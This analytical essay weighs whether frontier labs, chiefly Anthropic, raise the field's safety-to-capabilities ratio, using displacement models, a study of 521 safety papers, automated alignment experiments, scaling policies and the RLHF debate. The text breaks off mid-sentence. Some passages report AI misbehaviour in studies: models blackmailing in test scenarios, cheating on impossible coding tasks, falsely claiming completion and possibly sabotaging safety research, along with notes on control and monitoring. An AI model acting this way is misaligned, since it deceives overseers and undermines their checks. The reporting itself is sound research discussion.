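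### A better ratio can still cost time

Suppose AI becomes dangerous once the field has made 500 units of capabilities progress, and that safety and capabilities both advance at constant rates. The safety work finished by then equals 500 times the field's ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress, so a higher ratio means the field has done more safety research by the time AI becomes dangerous.

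| Field | Ratio | Years to reach 500 | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab exists | 0.100 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Lab A, 80% displacement | 0.148 | 4.6 | 74 |
| Lab B, 90% displacement | 0.115 | 4.8 | 58 |
| Lab A, no displacement, rivals add 40 | 0.089 | 2.8 | 44 |

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time, and therefore less safety progress, at each level of capability. This argument fits the last row, where capabilities speed up by 80% and safety by only 60%, but not the second row, where Lab A adds a lot of safety work and hardly any speed.

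But in the second row the field makes 108 units of capabilities progress a year instead of 100, so the danger arrives after 4.6 years instead of 5. The extra 24 units of safety research can't speed up lawmaking, so a law or a new regulator that needs the full five years will be more than four months late.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between a timing mismatch, in which important changes reach the public faster than people can assess and respond to them, and a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The paper notes that a timing mismatch does not imply a widening gap, since existing rules may already cover the new behaviour. In Lab A's first case, the ratio improves but people have less time to respond.

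How much those months matter depends on which preparations can speed up along with AI. Forethought expects human intellectual abilities to lag far behind if AI automates its own research, which is one reason it wants forecasting and policy tools early. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty responses, such as unenforceable restrictions, but says it might also prompt useful reforms. In that case, the law might take four years instead of five, and Lab A's haste would have done less harm than in the simple calculation.

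Adding people may not speed up some safety research. Nate Soares makes this argument in *A note about differential technological development*, where he rejects the defence that a piece of research "advances alignment more than it advances capabilities". In his toy model, making AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If someone finishes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but brings AGI forward by two years, the four long pieces will be unfinished when it arrives, and the project will fail even if the work advanced alignment far more than capabilities.

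Soares says his real view is more complicated, and he chose the numbers to make the point. Readers raised some good objections in reply. One asked whether building AGI also has parts that nobody can hurry. If it does, work on the other parts might not bring AGI any closer, and it would be safe to advance them in exchange for progress on alignment. Another said that a practical craft of alignment might be enough for AI at around human level, which could then help with the next stage. Others noted that his examples are mostly mathematics and theory, whereas engineering has often moved quickly when many people worked on it. Soares nonetheless thinks that a large share of the people who justify their capabilities work at the big labs by saying they also help with alignment are doing more harm than good. Whether he is right depends a great deal on how much of alignment resembles mathematics.

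Extra time isn't automatically useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one lab that divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the model, some danger builds up each month that a powerful system is running, and some comes from each step to a more powerful one. Going slower spreads the same steps over more months, which adds to the monthly danger and leaves the danger from the steps unchanged. Slowing down therefore helps there only if safety research uses the extra time well.

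Gan illustrates the scale of this with a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as a proposed limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take about 17 months if all computing power went to safety. Development can last at most 30 months before a rival might catch up. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the value of Lab A's four lost months is also uncertain.

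Faster science can also raise the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a model in which large organisations get new technology first and use it for defence, while the threat comes from small organisations that get it some years later. Faster science widens the gap between the two. With a ten-year delay, the large organisations are about 22% ahead if science improves by 2% a year, and about 48% ahead if it improves by 4%. This result is reassuring only if the threat comes from organisations that lag behind, which is not the case when a frontier AI developer loses control of its newest model.

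The constant rates in the table are also based on the assumption that a unit of safety work is worth the same whenever it happens. Guest and colleagues mention the view that safety research will be easier later, when researchers can study more dangerous systems and use better AI to help them. On that view, a low ratio today matters less than a low ratio in the final year. But the ratio would still have to rise at some point, and a developer that relies on this argument should be able to say when it will.

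### Choosing the baseline

So far the baseline has been a world in which the lab does not exist. A developer with a good record against that baseline can have a poor record against others. In Lab A's best case, displacement is 80% and the field is at 16/108. We can compare that actual world with three baselines, again using illustrative numbers.

| Baseline | Field's safety / capabilities | Baseline ratio | Does the actual Lab A (0.148) improve on it? |
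|---|---|---|---|
| No Lab A | 10 / 100 | 0.100 | Yes |
| A slower Lab A, with 6 units of safety and 20 of capabilities | 16 / 104 | 0.154 | No |
| A safety-only Lab A, with 6 units of safety | 16 / 100 | 0.160 | No |

Lab A could reply that it couldn't do such good safety work without frontier models and the money they bring in. Anthropic makes a version of this argument about its own research. By the table's figures, the actual Lab A does better than the safety-only version if giving up capabilities work would reduce its safety work by more than about 20%, and better than the slower version if slowing down would reduce it by more than about 10%. These are not large losses, so Lab A might well be right. But it has to show that its losses would exceed those figures, and showing that the field is better off with it than without it doesn't establish that.

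A slower developer is a realistic alternative. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". In Gan's model, a lab that waits doesn't have to give up frontier research for good. If its computing power quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the difference into safety. But the model leaves out how rivals behave in the meantime, which matters when a developer is judged by its effect on the whole field.

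The baseline with no Lab A is complicated because its staff and investors would still exist, and the evaluator has to assume where they would have gone. If its engineers would have built the same models at a rival, displacement is high for capabilities, and if its safety researchers would have carried on their work at a university, it is high for safety too. The evaluator can easily choose assumptions that favour one answer.

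Critics of the safety-minded labs can also choose a baseline that suits them. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* discusses the complaint that people worried about AI risk sped up AI by inspiring companies like DeepMind and OpenAI. It objects that these critics seem to assume safety would have been a focus anyway, so they remove the companies' capabilities work from their baseline but keep the companies' influence on safety. The essay instead removes both, by imagining a history in which the early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky never spoke to the companies' founders. It acknowledges the danger of reasoning from an invented history, and that danger grows the further back the history begins.

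Changing the date of the baseline can reverse the verdict on a developer. In Lab A's bad case, its founding takes the field from 10/100 to 16/180, and the ratio falls from 0.100 to 0.089. Now suppose that if Lab A closed, its rivals would keep doing their extra 40 units because they have already hired the people and built the data centres. Closing would leave the field at 10/140, or 0.071. Judged by the ratio alone, Lab A should not have been founded but should now stay open. But closing it would delay the 500-unit threshold from 2.8 years to 3.6, so someone who thinks laws matter more than safety research over the next few years could still want it closed.

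## What a frontier developer adds to the field's safety

A developer that pushes capabilities forward can still raise the field's ratio of safety to capabilities progress if it does enough safety work nobody else would have done. Anthropic says a major reason it exists is its belief that safety researchers need to work on frontier models.

In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. Many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and researchers may be unable to make progress on them without such systems to study. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI and debate, work only on large models. Methods can also behave differently as models grow, and Anthropic is worried about future models. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that convincing evidence of this will have to come from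 research on large models.

Anthropic thought small models weren't good enough for safety research, though it accepted that in principle they might have been. Its reason was that large models are qualitatively different from small ones, sometimes because of sudden changes that nobody predicted. It also worried that too much caution would limit the most safety-conscious researchers to systems far behind the frontier.

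These are reasons for safety researchers to have access to a frontier model, but not necessarily for a safety-minded company to build one. If other companies have frontier models anyway, researchers can pay to use them or take jobs at those companies. So the argument for building one needs a further premise, for example that rivals would keep outsiders away from unreleased models, or would be slower to do the same research. Another premise could be that an outsider who discovers a better way to train a model can't make anyone use it. Anthropic comes close to this when it says that research isn't enough and that an organisation also has to know how to put new findings into real systems quickly.

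### What 521 safety papers and posts needed

Whether safety research needs frontier models is partly a factual question. One 2026 analysis tried to answer it using 521 papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025, from three yearly surveys of technical AI safety research. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how far each one's main result depended on frontier models, based on the text, the publication date, the models used and information about the most capable model at the time. It scored 477 of the papers and posts and left the other 44 unscored for lack of evidence.

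The scale runs from 1 to 4. A contribution scores 1 if its result doesn't depend on running any AI model. One example is a set of formal definitions and proofs about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure of success that a system is trained on). A contribution scores 2 if smaller, older or specialised models were enough to produce the result. A defence against unforeseen failures scored 2 because its inventors demonstrated it on Llama 2 7B, a small model that anyone can download, and on two specialised systems.

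A score of 3 means stronger models made the research better, but the main result also held below the frontier. In one such study, leading models resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, and so did DeepSeek-R1, which was not a frontier model, in 79% of trials of the main scenario. A score of 4 means the result needed frontier capabilities or access, as when OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 to think through a written safety policy before answering.

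| Score | All scored | Highly cited | Frontier-lab author | Other known affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2: no frontier model needed | 64.4% | 44.8% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| 3: stronger models helped | 32.9% | 47.9% | 46.6% | 28.2% |
| 4: frontier model needed | 2.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 1.1% |

Only 13 of the 477 contributions needed a frontier model (bottom row). This suggests that the field could have reached most of its published safety results without frontier models, although about a third of the work would have been weaker.

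The more influential work made more use of strong models. The author counted a contribution as highly cited if it was in the top quarter by citations per year since publication. Of the 13 contributions that needed a frontier model, 7 were highly cited, or 54%, compared with 29% of those that scored 3 and 14% of those that scored 1 or 2. Frontier labs had a hand in 36.3% of the papers with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited ones. That works out at about 30% of the labs' papers reaching the highly cited group, against about 16% of everyone else's. (About a fifth of the dataset had no citation count, so these percentages are approximate.)

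This is the best evidence in the data for Anthropic's position, but it doesn't show that better models made the labs' papers influential. Labs also have money, well-known researchers and a large audience. A paper counts as a lab paper even if only one of its authors works at a lab. Citations measure attention, which is a weak guide to whether a paper made any AI system safer.

Of the 330 papers in the comparison of model access, only 1.8% relied solely on models that a lab kept to itself. Most (64.2%) used both closed models and models that anyone can download, and among highly cited papers the share was 72.0%. Researchers can usually rent a closed model from any company that sells one. Someone has to build those models, but most of this research didn't depend on Anthropic doing so.

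Despite the low scores, capabilities progress seems to have helped safety researchers a great deal by giving them reasonably good models, and much less by giving them the very best. Contributions scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% of the total before 2023 to 61.3% in 2023, probably because researchers had started using the good chat models that had become available. The frontier has moved a long way since then, but the mix of scores has barely changed. The share of contributions that needed a frontier model even fell, from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025.

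Scores varied widely between kinds of research. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 papers on interpretability. Of the papers on evaluations, which test what models can and will do, 62.5% scored 3. The highest share of frontier-dependent papers, 8.9%, was in control and monitoring, where researchers try to supervise a model that may be working against them. This is hard to practise on a model too weak to get around its supervisors. A developer that justifies its frontier models by the safety research they allow therefore has a better case if it does a lot of control work than if it mainly does interpretability.

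The 2.7% figure could be too low, because a paper had to give evidence that weaker models would not have been enough to score 4, and researchers who have a strong model seldom check. It could also be too high. The o1 paper scored 4 partly because it tested only o1, and a weaker model might have worked too. When the author rescored a random sample of 100 contributions with instructions that favoured Anthropic's view, 5% scored 4, compared with none under the normal instructions. The author also scored ten contributions by hand and agreed with the language model on five. The other five scores differed by one point. None of these disagreements involved a score of 4, so nobody has yet checked the most important category against human judgement.

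The dataset also leaves out unpublished work inside the labs, where research that needs frontier models is most likely to be. And because it only describes what researchers did, it can't show how much they would have achieved if capabilities had advanced more slowly.

The analysis tests some of Anthropic's reasons better than others. If most safety methods worked only on large models, far more than 13 contributions should have needed a large model. But papers published up to 2025 provide little evidence about dangers that appear only near human level. Anthropic could argue that a handful of results about those dangers will matter more than hundreds about older models.

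### Using frontier models to do safety research

In 2023 Anthropic mostly described frontier models as things to study. By 2026 the models could also do some of the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that already help develop their successors could help alignment researchers in the same way.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a small open model and had them fix one fault at a time. Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and shared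 the score with the others. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour. A method also failed if it made the small model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. A method that raises a model from 40% to 85% on a test, for example, closes three quarters of the gap. They combined three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test scored zero for that fault.

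The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. In another experiment, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

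The agents' lead over human researchers is less impressive than it looks from the headline figures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method had the highest of around 150 noisy scores. For these reasons Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The costs are easier to compare, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and they paid the researchers $150 an hour.

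Researchers outside a frontier lab, such as at a university, could have done most of this work. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.8, anyone can download the small models, and the team has published its software. Without Anthropic, outside researchers might have run much the same experiments on a rival's model.

One experiment did need a developer's cooperation, because outsiders don't normally have an unfinished frontier model to train. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly below Opus 4.8 on a general index of capability, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. The result covers only the ten faults that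 Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, though, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Whether automation will help safety or capabilities first

A model that speeds up safety research can speed up capabilities research too. One forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that affect how soon AI could make work in each area ten times faster. The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21, so the forecaster expects most capabilities research to speed up first.

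The two most heavily weighted factors, clear feedback and computing power, nearly cancelled out. Capabilities research scored much better on clear feedback (7.5 against 3.4), but a shortage of computing power held back safety research much less (8.1 against about 4.5, where higher is better). Most of the remaining difference came from three other factors. Capabilities research depends less on new insights, companies have more commercial reason to automate it, and a misaligned AI would be more likely to sabotage safety research. The weight on computing power would have to more than double to reverse the result. The ratings are rough, since they combine one person's judgement after about a week's work with the opinions of three AI models.

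Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why capabilities research gets much better feedback than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it, change the training and test again. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do something disastrous and watch what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real danger. People often make that judgement badly, and an AI agent trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they miss.

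Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a model passes five tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, a dangerous model will pass all five once in 100,000 cases. If all five have the same blind spot, it will pass them once in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents that share training data to share blind spots, so a large amount of automated research could make people much more confident than they should be.

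Some of the misbehaviour is already visible. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent re-ran the same method hoping for a luckier score. But Chen and colleagues had fixed tests to check against, and their agents did little to hide what they were doing.

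Known tests can also miss the worst problems. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours. Automated researchers can now work on the behaviours, but only because the failures had already happened.

A reader of the forecast objected that capabilities researchers will lose some of their advantage. To find out whether a new model is better at week-long tasks, they may have to run it for a week, while many safety tests take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues expect safety research to have a similar problem, because some of the harder failures may only show up when a model works for days. Their experiments went quickly because each attempt took half an hour. They worry that alignment will keep improving but more slowly than capability, where feedback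 is easier to get.

A frontier developer, unlike outsiders, can decide whether its new models are used for safety research before capabilities research. The forecaster suggests that it could spend a month using each new model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. It could also reserve part of its computing power for automated safety research, though that promise would need clearer wording than OpenAI's superalignment pledge. Without a rule like these, its best model will probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research. A developer that counts automated safety research as a benefit of its models should also count the capabilities research they automate.

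### How safety frameworks reached rivals and laws

A developer can also add to safety by influencing other companies and governments. Anthropic's clearest example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require at each. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They say these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

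Anthropic (2026) claims slightly less about the laws, saying that the principles behind such frameworks "helped to inform" early AI policy. It had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and it notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

A framework adds to safety only if it changes what a company does. Anthropic says that its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that some other companies now use similar filters for biological weapons. These filters change how models behave, although the evidence about Anthropic's motives for building them comes from Anthropic.

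Other parts of the plan went badly. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies might settle the matter, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Anthropic therefore couldn't make a convincing case for danger, even with the access to frontier models that it had said was essential for gathering the evidence.

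Estimating the spillover requires asking what would have happened without Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept of these policies in 2023, and that the first one followed that September. Governments then gave companies another reason to adopt them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to METR, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Some of the 11 companies might therefore have published one even if Anthropic had never existed.

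METR had no frontier model of its own, so it needed a company to try the idea of a frontier safety policy. The Seoul commitments might have been later or vaguer if companies had not already been working under such policies. Even after the commitments, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* at one point listed six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not yet published the framework they had agreed to publish.

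OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic when it wrote its framework, or it may have been developing the same idea and would have published first a few months later. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic made these frameworks appear sooner and influenced their contents. The size of its effect is unclear, but crediting it with all 11 would be too generous.

This part of its influence depends partly on being a frontier developer. METR could propose the idea without training any models, but only a company with a product to sell could show that the safeguards were practical for a business. Anthropic reports that it introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. That makes it hard for a rival to argue that nobody could run a business that way.

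Anthropic's example can also lower standards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Many other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adopting the public risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time. They later came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards at similar cost, which could raise standards again.

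Some invented numbers show how the total could change sign. Suppose each of the 11 companies does an extra 0.5 units of safety work a year because it has a framework, for a total of 5.5 units. If METR and the Seoul commitments would have led to 80% of this anyway, Anthropic's spillover is 1.1 units. If all 11 then followed Anthropic in loosening their commitments, and each did 0.2 units less, the field would lose 2.2 units and the spillover would fall to −1.1. Anthropic could reply that commercial pressure would have made its rivals loosen their commitments anyway, but that also depends on a guess about what would have happened without Anthropic.

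## What a frontier developer adds to the field's capabilities

A developer can do a lot for safety and still leave the field worse off if it makes capabilities advance sooner. The usual defence is that somebody else would have built similar models soon afterwards. Checking that defence requires knowing what rivals were already planning and how they reacted to the developer.

A frontier developer can speed up its rivals by publishing methods that they use. It can also show that something is possible, so rivals learn where to invest even if they never learn how the developer did it. And it can win customers and capital that rivals want, so they release products earlier and raise more money. Its effect on the field is smaller if others would have done the same work anyway, or if it keeps its results to itself.

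### How rivals pick up speed

Anthropic's founders published important capabilities research before the company existed. Anthropic says that several of them developed scaling laws at OpenAI in 2019. These formulas predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and size. The same team then led the training of GPT-3. Both results were public by the end of 2020, so any rival could learn that a bigger model was a fairly safe investment. Anthropic now keeps most of its capabilities research to itself, but the field still has what its founders published earlier.

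Demonstrations may have mattered more than papers. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and Google had plenty of chips. Yet the journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Google's leaders would not pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. DeepMind, Google's sister lab, had already put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody but OpenAI spent so freely on scaling before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that others would not have done the same work at the same time, but weaker evidence about whether they would have done it two or three years later.

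Customers and capital add to the pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview that Google's reaction to ChatGPT might be ten times more important than anything else that had happened. He added that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration.

### Claude, held back and then released

Anthropic could have started the rush that followed ChatGPT. It had a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. In March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was now "smaller". It didn't say whether Claude was still ahead.

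Forum users who discussed Anthropic's statement that month disagreed about how much the delay had achieved. One reader credited the company with passing up investment and publicity that most start-ups would have chased. The same reader ranked a developer's options from best to worst by how much they speed up AI: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, showing it off in public, and selling it to customers.

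Another reader replied that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude, and guessed with about 30% confidence that ChatGPT came about largely because someone had seen or heard about an impressive Claude demonstration. The reader offered no evidence from inside OpenAI. If the guess is right, the competitor best placed to respond to Claude learned enough to do so, even though Anthropic had kept it from the public.

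The first reader answered that OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT and should take the blame. That is fair, but a developer's marginal effect doesn't depend on who is to blame. If OpenAI would have waited longer without Claude, the early release counts towards Anthropic's effect on the race. If the leak made no difference, Anthropic's restraint delayed the rush by perhaps six to eight months, the time between finishing Claude and the release of ChatGPT.

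### The dispute over Claude 3

One participant in the same discussion had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay close to the leading developers, so that its research remained relevant, but not to lead. Claude 2 fitted that description, since it could take in longer texts than its rivals but was otherwise weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than its peers.

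Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, though they found no written one and relied mostly on what people remembered of conversations with Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly came away believing that Anthropic had committed to not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern recalled a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, from which he understood that Anthropic's policy was to train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to raise the standard.

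The critics also contrasted Amodei's public remark that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" with a prediction in a leaked pitch to investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. They doubted that investors would put billions into a company that always planned to come second.

Anthropic staff remembered things differently. One said that, even before joining, they had never thought the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. They had understood its strategy as advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research and thinking carefully about when to release models. By 2024, the same employee said, the company's approach was to scale and deploy models within the limits of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Others told a critic that staying behind might have been a priority for a while but had never been an explicit policy.

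Gwern pointed out that the two accounts of the strategy could both be true, because a company can have a large lead in private and still not release its best model. But the critics mainly objected to the ambiguity, which they thought had helped Anthropic attract money and safety-minded engineers. If so, the ambiguity also affects displacement. Rivals could not have hired engineers who would have refused to join a company that was racing, so more of those engineers' capabilities work is an addition to the field.

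The change in approach matters more than whether anyone broke a promise. A rule of staying behind the frontier depends on what other developers have released, and its purpose is to avoid pushing them to move faster. A rule of scaling only as fast as one's own safeguards allow doesn't have that purpose, so a company could follow it while its releases made every rival speed up.

People also disputed whether Claude 3 had pushed the frontier. Defenders said that, apart from one test of hard science questions, it was not much better than GPT-4 and did worse than a newer version of GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models using an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. In hindsight, the index puts the largest version, Claude 3 Opus, ahead, ending a lead that GPT-4 had held for 352 days. Any increase counts as a change of leader, so this doesn't show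 that Claude 3 Opus was ahead by much. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also led for 84 days later in 2024. Whatever Anthropic intended in 2022, it had begun releasing models that led the public frontier.

### A guess of three to five months

In 2023, a commenter on a forum essay about AI strategy estimated that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time until transformative AI by three to five months. The commenter presented this as a vague guess, based mostly on the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without Anthropic. The commenter argued that nobody else had deployed models as good as those two companies' at the time, so without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had little reason to hurry.

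The essay's author replied that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI closer by the same number of months. Research continues while a product is unreleased, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable if ChatGPT had come out later. An early release also gets policymakers' attention sooner, which may help slow things down. The commenter thought instead that an early release would attract money and talent whose effects would compound, so the final speed-up would exceed the initial one.

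The author worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, but less so after ChatGPT, because by then the race had already begun and one more careful lab would add little to it. On this view, the same company could speed up the race a lot in one year and only a little in the next. An estimate of Anthropic's effect in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about its effect in 2026.

### Would others have developed human-feedback training?

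Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had prompted a similar argument. Paul Christiano, who worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF had not yet had much effect on AI companies' profits, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have had more reason to use human feedback as it became more valuable. He also expected safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities by accident, because there were few of them and they weren't trying to speed up capabilities.

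Critics thought ChatGPT's success showed that Christiano was wrong. According to the investment bank UBS, it had about 100 million monthly users two months after launch. One critic argued that human-feedback training was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. No other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own version of this training, apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano answered that ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model and a convenient chat interface, and that its builders would have found this method or something equally good. The critic was not persuaded, because the leader of the team that built ChatGPT had safety motives too. Christiano needed an example from outside his own circle to show that the work would have happened anyway.

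Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, looked like such an example in early 2023. It was often hostile to users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had not used human-feedback training, and the critic concluded that the next-best method produced something nobody could sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself a lot, unlike earlier models trained without human feedback. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the case was weak evidence for either view.

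Another reader objected to Christiano's defence that his work made no difference to safety if others would have developed the technique anyway, and advanced capabilities if they wouldn't have. He replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". By that reasoning, his work could still have benefited safety, but getting the capabilities sooner was a downside. Christiano accepted this and wanted to weigh it against the benefit.

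He also admitted that the benefit had come more slowly than he had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers would therefore have lost less than he had expected by waiting for others to develop human-feedback training. He thought critics of his circle had a stronger case against the safety-minded researchers who had helped to train large language models in the first place than against human-feedback training.

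The critic thought ChatGPT had increased AI investment in 2023 by about $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. If progress were proportional to spending, one year of that increase would bring later progress forward by about one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed less than a week, which makes sense if extra money has diminishing returns. His estimate for the whole release of ChatGPT was higher because the release had other effects too. The critic's estimate was higher still, partly because he expected the new money to go to research aimed directly at AGI, where it might speed up progress three to five times as much.

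| Cause | Whose guess | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| Release of ChatGPT | His critic | 8–16 weeks |
| Anthropic's existence | The 2023 commenter | 3–5 months |

These estimates are all guesses, but accepting one can mean rejecting another. If Christiano is right that releasing ChatGPT at all brought powerful AI at most four weeks closer, Anthropic can hardly have brought it three months closer by making OpenAI release ChatGPT a little early. Anyone who accepts the last row has to believe that product releases matter much more than Christiano thinks.

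### Does holding back only store up progress?

In another reply to the charge that he had sped things up, Christiano argued that if safety researchers had avoided human-feedback training, people would have underestimated existing models for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they found out what the models could do. AI researchers call such unused potential an overhang. He applied the same reasoning to money. A field that spends little now can increase its spending very quickly later, so he would rather see transformative AI come from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one. He also expects most of the useful safety work to come late, which makes time gained early less valuable.

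To see when this argument works, suppose capabilities rise by 10 points a year and one developer has a method that would add another 10.

| Capabilities at the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the method in year 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Developer holds it back until year 3 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Developer releases it in year 1 and attracts new money, so the field then gains 12 a year | 20 | 32 | 44 | 56 |

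In the first two rows, the field reaches 40 points at the end of year 3. Holding the method back doesn't delay that level, but it moves the 20-point jump from year 1, when models are weak, to year 3, when they are stronger. Christiano had this situation in mind. In the bottom row, the early release also draws money into the field, so the field reaches 40 points about four months sooner.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 reply to Christiano, rejects using up an overhang on purpose. It argues that doing so is not clearly different from discovering new capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason in steps. For a few years, only a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it. Once it became widely known, labs began training models to reason this way, and the models improved significantly. The essay claims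 that the delay before the technique became widely known had drastically slowed progress, though a reader asked what the evidence for "drastically" was.

The essay also argues that small advances have large effects later because progress compounds. One commenter objected that this doesn't follow from the exponential curve in its own illustration. Suppose capabilities C grow at a rate proportional to their current level:

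> dC/dt = kC

Suppose capabilities C grow exponentially at rate k, so that they double every (ln 2)/k years. An advance that multiplies C by m brings every later level forward by (ln m)/k years. If capabilities double once a year, a 5% advance brings later levels forward by about 26 days, whether it comes ten years before AI becomes dangerous or one year before. This lead stays constant even though the absolute difference in capabilities with and without the advance keeps growing.

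Another commenter suggested that early advances might matter more if growth were hyperbolic, as it could be if better AI speeds up AI research. In a simple version of that model,

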